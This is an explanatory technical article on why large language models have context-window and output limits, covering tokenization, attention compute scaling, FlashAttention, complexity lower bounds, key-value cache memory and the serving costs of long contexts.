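# Context window limits in large language models: where token caps come from and why long contexts are costly

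## Tokens, context windows and output limits

A large language model takes in text and continues it one token at a time. A token is often a word or part of a word. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that it can handle in one request. Most commercial models also have an output limit, a lower cap on the number of tokens, including any reasoning, that the model may generate in one response. At the end of 2026, the leading models have context windows of about a million tokens and output limits mostly around an eighth of that.

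Several factors limit the context window and the output length. The computation and memory a model needs both grow with the length of the text. A model also needs a way to represent each token's position, and the method may fail at lengths that never occurred in training. Training on long sequences is expensive, and long documents are scarce. Companies also set limits for their products, sometimes well below what the model could process.

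### Tokens

Before a model receives any text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed list, the model's vocabulary. A short common word is usually one token, while a long or rare word takes several. According to Google's developer guide *Understand and count tokens*, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. At that rate, a window of 1,048,576 tokens holds roughly 630,000 to 840,000 words, which is more than *War and Peace*.

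The rate is approximate because the count depends on the tokenizer as well as the text. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the tokenizer in Claude Haiku 5.5 produces more tokens for the same text than the one in Claude Haiku 4.5, so two models with the same nominal window size may hold different amounts of text. Model makers also round their figures, and some count a K as 1,000 tokens while others count 1,024. A window of "256K" can mean 262,144 tokens, and "1M" can mean 1,000,000 or 1,048,576.

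### One window for input and output

A model processes the prompt, produces one token, appends it to the prompt, and then produces the next token from the longer sequence. It processes the tokens it has produced in the same way as the tokens the user sent, so input and output have to fit into the same window.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes the exact split for one of its strongest models. On OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a reference page for developers, the context window is 1,050,000 tokens, the maximum input is 922,000 and the maximum output is 128,000. The maximum input and the maximum output add up exactly to the window. If W is the context window and O is the output limit, then any request has to meet two conditions:

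input + output ≤ W

output ≤ O

For most requests, only the output limit matters. If a developer sends GPT-6 Astra a prompt of 100,000 tokens, 950,000 tokens of the window remain free, but the response still stops at 128,000. The window matters when the prompt is very long, and OpenAI and Anthropic handle that case differently. OpenAI caps the input at W − O, which leaves room for a full-length response. Anthropic has no such cap on its recent models. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, its API accepts a request even if the input plus the requested output would exceed the window, and generation stops when the window is full. Claude Fable 5.2, with a window of 1M tokens, could therefore take a prompt of 950,000 tokens and have about 50,000 left for the response. The same prompt is too long for GPT-6 Astra, which has a slightly larger window but caps the input at 922,000 tokens.

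Anthropic counts the text a user types toward the context window, along with the developer's standing instructions, every earlier message in the conversation, documents, images, the descriptions of any tools the model may use, and the results those tools return. Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer, which counts toward both the window and the output limit. With an output limit of 128,000 tokens, a model that uses 100,000 on reasoning has 28,000 left for the answer. On recent Claude models, the reasoning from earlier turns stays in the conversation by default, so it also counts as input in every later request.

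A conversation can still run longer than the window. Software usually handles this through compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a shorter summary. Anthropic's chat product does this automatically when a conversation nears the limit, for paying users who have code execution switched on. The user still sees one unbroken conversation, while the model receives a summary and the most recent messages.

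### Limits at the end of 2026

The output limit works differently in Google's newest models than in OpenAI's and Anthropic's. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), Gemini 4 Neon, which became generally available on November 18, has a single limit of 1,048,576 tokens for input and output combined. The model generates up to 65,536 output tokens in one segment, and a developer can extend the response segment by segment until the window is full. For instance, a prompt of 48,576 tokens leaves a million tokens for output, which would take sixteen segments.

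The table below compares these models with an open-weights model, which anyone can download and run because its maker has published the numbers that make it up. The open-weights model's figures come from Google Cloud's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT* and apply to the version that Google runs for its customers.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Output limit (tokens) | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1M | 128K | Anthropic |
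| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 (input at most 922,000) | 128,000 | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,048,576 | 65,536 per segment, extendable to the rest of the window | Google Cloud |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B (open weights) | 262,144 | 128,000 | Google Cloud |

A context window of a million tokens has become something of a standard. Meta's Muse models and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 became available on Google's platform in November 2026 with windows of that size.

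Context windows grew about a thousandfold in the five years to 2024, doubling about every six months. OpenAI's GPT-2 had a window of 1,024 tokens in 2019, and GPT-3 had 2,048 in 2020. In 2023 OpenAI offered GPT-4 with 8,192 or 32,768 tokens, and Anthropic offered Claude with 100,000. Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro with a million in February 2024. Most leading models have stayed near a million since then, though Meta advertised ten million for Llama 4 Scout in 2025.

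Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists an input limit of 1M tokens for every model it compares from Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 2.5, while the output limit rises from 8K in the 1.5 and 2.0 models to 64K in the 2.5 models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) gives the same limits, 1M and 64K, for Gemini 3.6 Flash in July 2026. Google therefore raised the output limit eightfold without enlarging the window, which suggests that the two limits have partly different causes.

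### How a transformer processes text

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers whose length, d, is the model's width. The vectors pass through a stack of L layers, where L is the model's depth. Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs a revised vector of the same length for each. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for each entry in the vocabulary and uses these probabilities to pick the next token.

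The largest version of GPT-3 had a depth of 96 layers and a width of 12,288. Depth and width do not directly set the size of the context window, because the same layers, with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), can process ten tokens or a hundred thousand. Both do affect how much computation a long text requires, and perhaps what a model can work out from it.

*Primers • Gemma 4*, an online introduction to Google's open models, lists four components in each layer: multi-head attention, a feed-forward network, residual connections and normalization. The feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. Residual connections add a component's input to its output so that the original information is preserved, and normalization keeps the numbers at a steady scale. Only attention moves information between tokens, so it is the only component whose work per token grows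 with the length of the text.

Attention works as follows. In each head, the model multiplies every token's vector by three matrices of weights and obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To process token i, the head takes the query of that token, qᵢ, and computes its dot product with the key kⱼ of every token j up to and including i. It divides the result by the square root of the length of the key, dₕ, which gives a score:

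sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₕ

A high score means that token j matters a good deal to token i. The head then turns the scores into positive fractions that sum to 1, using the softmax function, and adds up the values vⱼ in those proportions:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Suppose the third token in a text has scores of 2, 1 and 0 with the first token, the second token and itself. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for the third token, oᵢ, consists mostly of the first token's value.

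A layer runs many such heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combines their outputs into one vector of length d. GPT-3 had 96 heads in each layer, each with keys of 128 numbers, and 96 × 128 equals the model's width of 12,288. Comparing every token with every earlier token, as here, is called full attention. Many recent models restrict the comparison in some layers to save computation.

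A model handles a request in two phases, prefill and decoding. During prefill, it processes the input tokens in parallel, since they are all available from the start. During decoding, it generates the response one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before it. The model can therefore process a 100,000-token prompt in a few large pieces, but it needs roughly 100,000 sequential passes to generate a response of the same length. Each decoding step uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so the model stores them in memory, in a key-value cache, instead of recomputing them.

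Training sets the model's weights in several stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token throughout an enormous collection of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Developers usually do most of this on fairly short sequences and switch to longer ones near the end, a stage called long-context extension. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses to a set of tasks, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. Current models acquire much of their tendency to reason at length in this stage. Training on long responses this way is slow because the model must first decode each one in full.

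### Four ceilings

A statement such as "this model has a limit of 200,000 tokens" is ambiguous, because at least four different ceilings can stand behind it.

One limit on context length is the number of positions the model can represent. The attention score formula does not include token positions, so a model needs a position encoding, which represents each token's place in the sequence. GPT-2 and GPT-3 used a table with one learned vector for each position. GPT-2's table had 1,024 rows, so the model had no vector for token 1,025 and could not process it. Most current models use a formula instead, commonly rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on position. The formula gives an angle for any position, so these models have no hard limit of this kind.

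A large language model has a trained length, the longest sequence used in its training. Past this length, the model still produces text and gives no error message, but the quality often drops because its weights were never trained on tokens so far apart. Accuracy also tends to decline below the trained length as the context fills up.

Memory and time limit the usable context length, and these limits depend on the hardware as much as on the model. The key-value cache grows with every token and eventually no longer fits in the machine's memory. The open-weight Gemma 4 models, for example, have windows of up to 256K tokens, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, but someone running one on a home computer may run out of memory long before that. Even with enough memory, the wait for the first token of the response can become too long for the product.

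The served limit is the cap that a provider sets on a particular product. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, has a window of 1M tokens for developers who use it through Anthropic's own API or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, subscribers get 500K in the chat product and the full 1M in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work. The older Claude Opus 4.6 has a window of 500K in chat, 200K in Cowork and, for users who select the option, 1M in Claude Code.

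If the same model name means the same weights in every product, position encoding and trained length cannot explain these differences, because a model that handles a million tokens in one product can handle them in another. The lower limits must then be Anthropic's choice. Anthropic does not give a reason, but cost is a plausible one, since subscribers pay by the month and a long conversation takes more computation at every turn. A product may also use less than its nominal window. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 has a 1M-token window in Cowork, but the software compacts the conversation at 500K.

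Output limits, too, are mostly set by providers. A transformer uses the same machinery for input and output, so in principle it could keep decoding until the window is full, and Google now more or less permits this with Gemini 4. Providers usually stop it much earlier because decoding takes time and money, and because of the length of the responses in training.

Providers can also discourage long requests without forbidding them. OpenAI charges twice the usual input rate and 1.5 times the usual output rate for any request to GPT-6 Astra with more than 272K input tokens, while Anthropic charges its standard price across a 1M window. Providers also cap usage. The lowest tier OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra allows 1,000,000 tokens a minute, slightly less than a single request that fills the window.

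## How computation grows with sequence length, depth and width

A token near the end of a long prompt takes more arithmetic to process than one near the beginning, because attention compares it with every earlier token. If a model's dimensions are public, anyone can estimate the difference with a few multiplications. In a large model, attention adds little to the computation for a short prompt, but it accounts for most of the computation at a million tokens.

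### The cost of one token

Researchers measure computation in FLOPs. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or multiplication. For each token, a transformer multiplies vectors by its weights and attends to earlier tokens.

A model does the same amount of computation with its weights for every token. When it multiplies a vector by a matrix, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a model that uses N weights per token does about 2N FLOPs for each token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated their models' computation this way in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still uses this rule.

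In a standard model, N follows from the depth L and the width d. Each layer has four attention matrices of d² weights: one each for the queries, keys and values, and one that combines the outputs of the heads. The feed-forward network usually expands the vector from d numbers to 4d and then shrinks it back, which takes two matrices of 4d² weights. A layer therefore has 12d² weights, and the whole model has

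N ≈ 12Ld²

The formula leaves out the table of vocabulary vectors and a few small items. For GPT-3, which has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, it gives 174 billion weights, close to the 175 billion that OpenAI reports.

The work of attention depends on where the token stands. Suppose n tokens come before it. In each head, the model computes the dot product of the token's query with n keys of length dₕ, at about 2dₕ FLOPs per key. It then multiplies each of the n values by its fraction and adds up the results, at another 2dₕ FLOPs per value. One head therefore does 4ndₕ FLOPs. If the combined size of the heads in a layer equals the width, as it does in GPT-3, then a layer does 4nd FLOPs and the model does

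attention for one token ≈ 4Lnd

Attention compares tokens by multiplying their vectors by one another, a step that uses no weights. Two models with the same number of weights can therefore need different amounts of computation for attention.

In a sequence of n tokens, the first token has nothing before it and the last has nearly n tokens before it, so the average is n/2. The average attention cost per token is 2Lnd, and the cost of a whole prompt is

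total ≈ 2Nn + 2Ldn²

The second term is the quadratic cost of attention. If the prompt becomes ten times as long, this term grows a hundredfold.

Some published formulas give twice this amount of computation for attention because they count every pair of tokens, including those in which the second token comes later. A simple program scores these pairs and then discards the results, while an efficient one skips them. According to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), this difference in counting is the most important discrepancy between the commonly used formulas. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a language model for code, counts only the half that the model needs, as the formulas here do.

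### Where attention overtakes the weights

Attention costs as much as the weights when 2Lnd equals 2N. With N ≈ 12Ld², this gives

2Lnd = 24Ld²

n = 12d

Adding layers increases the computation for the weights and for attention in the same proportion, so depth doesn't change the crossover, the sequence length at which the two are equal. Doubling the width quadruples the computation for the weights but only doubles it for attention, so the crossover moves to a sequence twice as long.

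At about 147,000 tokens, attention in GPT-3 would require as much computation as the weights. The model's window was 2,048 tokens, and at that length attention added about 1.4% to the computation for the weights. Kaplan and colleagues worked with contexts of about a thousand tokens and left the attention term out of their estimates of training computation.

Other sources put the crossover elsewhere because they count differently. *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) gives 12d for models like GPT-2 and 6d for older models like BERT, which read text in both directions and so need every pair of tokens. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives 8d. It assumes a feed-forward network with three matrices instead of two, which brings the weights to 16d² per layer, and it counts all pairs of tokens.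 Counting only earlier tokens would move its crossover to 16d. The textbook concludes that for large models the quadratic growth in computation "is not actually a huge obstacle" to training on longer contexts. That is reasonable for contexts of tens of thousands of tokens, but much less so for a million.

The amount of arithmetic in attention, 2Lnd, grows with both depth and width, but for a fixed number of weights, a wide, shallow model needs less of it than a narrow, deep one. Kaplan and colleagues compared a model of 6 layers and width 4,288 with one of 48 layers and width 1,600, the shape of the largest GPT-2. By the formula, both have about 1.4 billion weights, but the shallow model does only a third as much attention arithmetic. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, was within 3% of the deeper model's. This suggests that a developer could reduce the computation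 that long contexts require by building wider models with fewer layers. The experiment used short contexts, though, and a shallow model may do worse on tasks that require several steps of reasoning over a long text.

Many current models are mixture-of-experts models, which have many feed-forward networks, called experts, in a layer and send each token through only a few of them. The weights a model uses for a given token are its active parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and a smaller one with 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active.

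Only active parameters count toward N in the formulas. The general crossover is

n = N / (Ld)

so a model with fewer active parameters at the same depth and width reaches it sooner. If a model has 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and 70 billion active parameters, attention catches up with the weights at about 107,000 tokens. With 35 billion active parameters, it catches up at about 53,000. The experts save computation on every token but leave attention as expensive as before, so attention takes a larger share of what remains.

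DeepSeek's own figures imply that attention made up most of DeepSeek-V3.2's computation at a context of a million tokens. At that length, the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs only 27% as many FLOPs per token, even though it has more active parameters, so the saving cannot have come from the weights. DeepSeek-V4 saves computation by compressing the record of earlier tokens and attending to only part of it in some layers, so the formula for full attention does not apply to it.

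### Llama 3 70B at a million tokens

Meta's Llama 3 70B is a convenient example because its dimensions are public and it uses full attention in every layer. It has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. According to *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026), the model has 64 query heads of size 128, so their combined size equals the width, as the formula assumes. It has only 8 heads for keys and values, each shared by several query heads. Sharing saves memory but doesn't change the amount of attention arithmetic, because the model still computes separate comparisons for each query head.

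The simple rule of 12d puts the crossover at about 98,000 tokens. The model has slightly more weights than 12Ld², and with the full 70 billion the crossover is

70,000,000,000 / (80 × 8,192) ≈ 107,000 tokens

The larger Llama 3 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, double that of the smaller model. Its crossover point nearly doubles accordingly, to about 196,000 tokens.

The table below applies the formulas to prompts of different lengths. The last column assumes a GPU that sustains 400 trillion FLOPs per second, about 40% of the peak rate of Nvidia's H100 chip in 16-bit arithmetic. Meta's version 3.1 of the model has a 128K-token window, so the last two rows are hypothetical.

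| Prompt length (tokens) | Weights, per token (trillion FLOPs) | Attention, average per token (trillion FLOPs) | Whole prompt (FLOPs) | Time on one GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,096 | 0.14 | 0.005 | 6.0 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 seconds |
| 32,768 | 0.14 | 0.043 | 6.0 × 10¹⁵ | 15 seconds |
| 107,000 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 3.0 × 10¹⁶ | 75 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14 | 1.31 | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1 hour |
| 10,000,000 | 0.14 | 13.1 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 92 hours |

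In a million-token prompt, attention takes about 9 times as much computation as multiplying by the weights, and each token takes about 10 times as much computation as it would in a 4K prompt. A GPU that could process a million tokens in about six minutes as separate 4K prompts would need an hour to process them as a single prompt.

These are averages over the prompt. The last of the million tokens attends to all the others, so its attention takes 2.6 trillion FLOPs, about 19 times as many as the computation with the weights. Each token the model generates after such a prompt takes at least as much computation. But decoding time often depends less on arithmetic than on how fast the GPU can read the stored keys and values from memory.

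The effect of doubling a prompt also depends on its length. Sebastian Raschka points out that going from 8K to 16K tokens quadruples the number of attention scores but does not make the whole model four times slower. By the formula, Llama 3 70B does about 2.1 times as much arithmetic after that doubling, and about 3.6 times as much when going from 500,000 tokens to a million.

The assumed speed is realistic. *Transformer math*, a guide from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, reports 150 to 180 trillion FLOPs per second during training on Nvidia's older A100 chip. At 180 trillion, the million-token prompt would take a little over two hours. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) provides a more direct check. It reports that an 8-bit version of Llama 3 405B processed a 128K prompt in 5.85 seconds on eight machines. If each machine held eight GPUs, as is usual,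 the formulas imply a little over 450 trillion FLOPs per second for each GPU.

A provider can also shorten the wait by dividing a prompt among many GPUs. In the same experiments, the time for a long enough prompt halved whenever the number of machines doubled. If the work were divided perfectly among 64 GPUs, the million-token prompt for Llama 3 70B would take about a minute, though the provider would still pay for about an hour of GPU time.

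### FlashAttention

With the textbook way of computing attention, memory use also grows quadratically with sequence length. For a sequence of n tokens, this method stores the score of every pair of tokens in an n-by-n table, applies the softmax to each row, and multiplies the table by the values. At a million tokens, the table for one head in one layer has a trillion entries. At two bytes each, it would need 2 terabytes, far more than a GPU can hold.

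FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids storing this table. It computes the softmax piece by piece, as Rabe and colleagues had described the year before. FlashAttention loads a block of keys and values into the GPU's small, fast on-chip memory, computes the scores for that block, adds their contribution to a running result, and discards the scores.

For each query, the program keeps the largest score so far, m, the running sum of exponentials, ℓ, and the running weighted sum of values, o. When a new block of scores sⱼ arrives, it updates all three:

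m′ = max(m, largest sⱼ in the block)

ℓ′ = exp(m − m′) ℓ + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − m′)

o′ = exp(m − m′) o + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − m′) vⱼ

After the last block, the output is o / ℓ. Subtracting the largest score keeps the exponentials from becoming too large for the computer to represent. Whenever a new largest score appears, the factor exp(m − m′) rescales the earlier sums to match it.

Suppose the program processes the token from the earlier example, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, but starts with only the 1 and 0. The largest score so far is 1, and the running sum is exp(0) + exp(−1) = 1.368. When the program reaches the score of 2, it multiplies the old sum by exp(−1), which gives 0.503, and adds exp(0) = 1 to get 1.503. The fraction for the score of 2 is 1 / 1.503, or about 0.67, the same as when the program computes all three scores together.

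FlashAttention therefore gives the same result as the textbook method, apart from rounding, and needs only a small, constant amount of working memory for each query. It still computes a score for every pair, so the arithmetic remains quadratic and the FLOP counts in the table above do not change. It saves time because the GPU no longer writes the scores to its slower main memory and reads them back. In EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX training software, it raised the speed of an A100 from 150 to 180 trillion FLOPs per second.

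### Whether attention has to be quadratic

An algorithm might be able to compute attention without going through every pair of tokens. Between 2022 and 2024, several computer scientists published proofs that no such algorithm could be much faster than quadratic if a well-known conjecture was true, but the conjecture was disproved in October 2026.

The conjecture is the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which concerns a problem called k-SAT. A k-SAT formula has v variables, each either true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause lists up to k variables with a value for each, and is satisfied if at least one of those variables has its listed value. The task is to decide whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause. Trying all the assignments takes about 2^v steps. Under SETH, no algorithm does substantially better for large k: for every ε > 0, there is a k for which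 k-SAT cannot be solved in 2^((1−ε)v) steps.

A problem called Orthogonal Vectors connects SETH to attention. Given two lists of n vectors of zeros and ones, the task is to decide whether some vector in the first list has a dot product of zero with some vector in the second. A k-SAT formula with v variables can be turned into this problem by splitting the variables into two halves and listing all 2^(v/2) assignments for each half. Each partial assignment becomes a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the assignment satisfies the clause and 1 if it does not. Two partial assignments, one from each half, together satisfy the formula exactly when their vectors have a dot product of zero. Each list has n = 2^(v/2) vectors, so n² equals 2^v. An algorithm that solved Orthogonal Vectors in n^1.9 steps would therefore solve k-SAT in about 2^(0.95v) steps for every k, which SETH rules out.

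Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022), in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, showed that attention can solve the Orthogonal Vectors problem. They first convert it into the question of whether any pair has a dot product of at least t. They use the first list of vectors as queries and the second as keys, multiply the keys by 2 ln n, and set every value to 1. Without the softmax's final division, the output for each query is a sum of n exponentials. If no pair reaches t, every output is at most n · n^(2(t−1)). If a pair does, some output is at least n^(2t), which is at least n times as large. A program can therefore run attention once and check the n outputs to determine whether any of the n² pairs reaches t. The proof also covers attention with the full softmax and approximations with a fixed percentage error.

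Alman and Song (2023) showed in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* that an algorithm can approximate attention in nearly linear time when the numbers in the queries and keys are small enough. If SETH holds, a close approximation takes nearly quadratic time when those numbers can be larger.

*Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (Alman and Yu, 2024) extended the argument to models that replace attention. Under SETH, no model that runs in substantially less than quadratic time can always find the most similar or least similar pair among n documents, whatever its design or weights. A single attention unit can decide whether any pair is more similar, or less similar, than a given threshold.

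All of these results assume SETH, which was refuted in October 2026 when OpenAI published a proof that the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, along with a version checked by the proof assistant Lean. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that SETH implies the weaker hypothesis, so SETH must also be false. For any fixed k, OpenAI's algorithm solves k-SAT with v variables in a number of steps that grows more slowly than 2^(cv) for any c > 0. Anthropic published another proof soon afterwards, and Cook (2026) reported a simpler one in November in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

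The refutation does not provide a faster way to compute attention. The older proofs show that fast attention would lead to a fast algorithm for k-SAT, but not that a fast algorithm for k-SAT would lead to fast attention. Orthogonal Vectors may still require nearly quadratic time, though this is now a separate conjecture. If it does, the argument of Duman Keles and colleagues still holds. The new algorithm also has no practical use so far. According to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the version that attains OpenAI's main bound tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

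Even while SETH seemed secure, the lower bounds did not rule out fast approximations on ordinary text. They apply to worst-case inputs, such as the artificial vectors in the proof, and a model may never encounter anything like them. They also describe how computation grows for very large n, so they still allow a program to be ten times faster at a million tokens.

Small scores, for instance, allow a shortcut. When a score s is close to zero, exp(s) is approximately 1 + s, and the sum over earlier tokens becomes

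Σⱼ (1 + q · kⱼ) vⱼ = Σⱼ vⱼ + Σⱼ (q · kⱼ) vⱼ

The program can add up the values, and the products of keys and values, once as it moves through the text and reuse these sums for every query, so computation grows linearly with n. Larger scores require more terms of the series, and computation grows exponentially with the number of terms. Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues found in *Support Basis* that the numbers in real models are rarely as small as Alman and Song's fast algorithm requires, and proposed a method that does not require such small numbers.

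A different approximation is possible when attention scores are large and uneven. According to lecture notes from the University of Virginia, each token in practice tends to attend strongly to only a few earlier ones. If a program could find those few with little computation, it could skip most of the others without changing the output much, though it would not be guaranteed to find them in every text.

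## The key-value cache and the cost of each generated token

Arithmetic takes up most of the time a model spends processing a long prompt, but reading from memory usually takes longer than arithmetic when the model generates its response. For each new token, the GPU has to read the model's weights and the keys and values of all earlier tokens. In a long conversation, the keys and values can take up more memory than the weights.

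### Why the model stores keys and values

A token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so later text cannot change its keys and values in any layer. The model can therefore compute them once and keep them in the key-value cache. It discards the queries because they are not needed to process later tokens.

Without a cache, Llama 3 70B would have to reprocess its whole context for each new token. At 100,000 tokens, this would take about 2.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, or more than a minute on a GPU that sustains 400 trillion FLOPs per second. With a cache, the same token takes 0.4 trillion FLOPs, about a millisecond of arithmetic. The cache takes up memory, however, and grows by the same amount with every token.

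### The size of the cache

The model stores one key and one value per token for every key-value head in every layer. If a layer has hₖᵥ such heads of size dₕ, and each number takes b bytes, then

cache per token = 2 × L × hₖᵥ × dₕ × b

In GPT-3, each of the 96 heads in each of the 96 layers stores a key and a value for every token, with 128 numbers in each. At two bytes per number, a single token, typically about four characters of text, takes up 4.7 MB in the cache. A full window of 2,048 tokens needs 9.7 GB, and a million tokens would need 4.7 TB.

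Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and a head size of 128, so its cache is much smaller:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

The cache comes to 43 GB at 131,072 tokens and 328 GB at a million. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of memory, and the newer B300 has 288 GB. Neither GPU could hold the million-token cache on its own, even without the weights, which take another 140 GB at two bytes each. Storing the keys and values at one byte per number would halve the cache, with some loss of precision.

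### Multi-query and grouped-query attention

In the original transformer, every query head has its own keys and values. In 2019, Noam Shazeer of Google proposed multi-query attention, in which all the query heads in a layer share a single key-value head. This divides the size of the cache by the number of heads, but the model's answers tend to get somewhat worse, and training can become unstable.

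Grouped-query attention, which Ainslie and colleagues at Google introduced in 2023, divides the query heads into groups that each share one key-value head. In Llama 3 70B, 64 query heads form 8 groups of 8. Ainslie and colleagues also converted existing models by averaging the key heads and the value heads within each group, then continuing training with about 5% of the original pretraining computation. The converted models were nearly as good as the originals and nearly as fast as models with multi-query attention.

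The table below shows what each choice would mean for a model with the other dimensions of Llama 3 70B.

| Key-value heads per layer | Cache per token | At 131,072 tokens | At 1,000,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 (one per query head) | 2.6 MB | 344 GB | 2,621 GB |
| 8 (grouped-query) | 328 KB | 43 GB | 328 GB |
| 1 (multi-query) | 41 KB | 5.4 GB | 41 GB |

Eight key-value heads is a convenient number because a typical server has eight GPUs. If the server splits each layer across them, each GPU can hold one head. With multi-query attention, every GPU would need its own copy of the single head, so the server would save no memory compared with using eight heads.

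With one key-value head per query head, the cache grows with both the depth and width of the model, as the arithmetic of attention does. Grouped-query attention also lets the developer fix the number and size of the key-value heads, so that the cache grows only with depth. Llama 3 405B is twice as wide as the 70B model and has almost six times as many weights, but both have 8 key-value heads of size 128. The larger model's cache takes 516,096 bytes per token, only 1.6 times as much as the 70B model's, because it has 126 layers instead of 80. A small model's cache is large relative to its weights. Llama 3.1 8B has 16 GB of weights, while its cache takes 17 GB for one user with a full 128K window.

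Some newer models shrink the cache further by compressing the keys and values or by keeping them in only some layers.

### Decoding and memory bandwidth

A GPU keeps the weights and the cache in its main memory and has to move them to its processing units before calculating with them. An H100 can move about 3.35 terabytes per second and perform up to about 990 trillion FLOPs per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so it can do roughly 300 FLOPs in the time it takes to read one byte. If a task requires fewer FLOPs per byte than that, the processing units spend part of their time waiting for data.

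In prefill, the GPU reads each weight and uses it for thousands of tokens, so it rarely waits for memory. In decoding for a single user, it uses each two-byte weight for one token, doing one multiplication and one addition, or one FLOP per byte. Eight H100s need about 5.2 milliseconds to read the weights of Llama 3 70B and less than a tenth of a millisecond to do the arithmetic for one token.

Providers therefore decode for many users at once. The GPU reads each weight and applies it to the newest token of every request in the batch, so 100 requests share one reading of the weights. The requests normally cannot share a cache, because each user has a different conversation. In Llama 3 70B, eight query heads use each key and value, so attention performs 8 FLOPs per byte of cache read, however many requests the batch contains. Without grouped-query attention, it would perform one.

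If B is the number of requests in the batch, the GPU time for each generated token is roughly

time per token ≈ (weights / B + cache of one request) / bandwidth

where the weights and the cache are in bytes. A longer context raises this time in two ways. It enlarges the cache the GPU has to read, and it reduces B, because fewer large caches fit in memory.

Suppose a provider runs Llama 3 70B on eight H100s, which together have 640 GB of memory and 26.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth. The weights take 140 GB, which leaves 500 GB for caches. The table assumes that the caches fill this space and that the GPUs read at full speed. It also assumes that each GPU costs $3.85 an hour, the price that Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) used in *You don't need long context*.

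| Context of each request (tokens) | Cache of each request | Requests that fit | Tokens per second, all requests | Cost per million output tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,096 | 1.3 GB | 372 | 15,600 | $0.55 |
| 16,384 | 5.4 GB | 93 | 3,900 | $2.20 |
| 131,072 | 43 GB | 11 | 480 | $18 |
| 1,000,000 | 328 GB | 1 | 57 | $149 |

A real system would be slower, but the proportions are still informative. Once the caches fill the memory, the cost of a token is almost proportional to the length of the context. Users would hardly notice, since each receives between 42 and 57 tokens per second in every row, but the same eight GPUs can serve fewer of them as contexts get longer.

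A provider can also shrink the batch on purpose. With 10 requests of 16,384 tokens instead of 93, each user would receive about 138 tokens per second, 3.3 times as many, but the cost per token would be 2.8 times as high. Companies sell faster output at a higher price under names such as "fast mode". For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic offers up to 2.5 times the usual output speed at twice the price, but does not disclose how.

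Mixture-of-experts models gain less from sharing weight reads across a batch. For a single user, the GPU reads only the few experts that the current token needs. In a large batch, different tokens need different experts, so the GPU may read nearly all of them at each step.

### Measurements on current models

Belcak and colleagues measured the effect on three recent open-weights mixture-of-experts models. A generated token cost 3.6 times as much with a 256K window as with a 16K window for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times as much for Kimi K2.6, and 7 times as much for Qwen 3 Coder Next.

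They ran the models on H100s with vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. Qwen 3 Coder Next ran on eight GPUs and the other two on sixteen, the smallest setups that could hold the weights and a cache at the longest window tested. For each window size, they drew request lengths uniformly at random. The server had already processed the input, so the test timed only decoding, and every request generated 1,024 tokens. They then varied the number of simultaneous requests, kept the setting with the most output tokens per second, and converted the result to dollars using the hourly price of the GPUs. Repeated runs differed by at most 2%.

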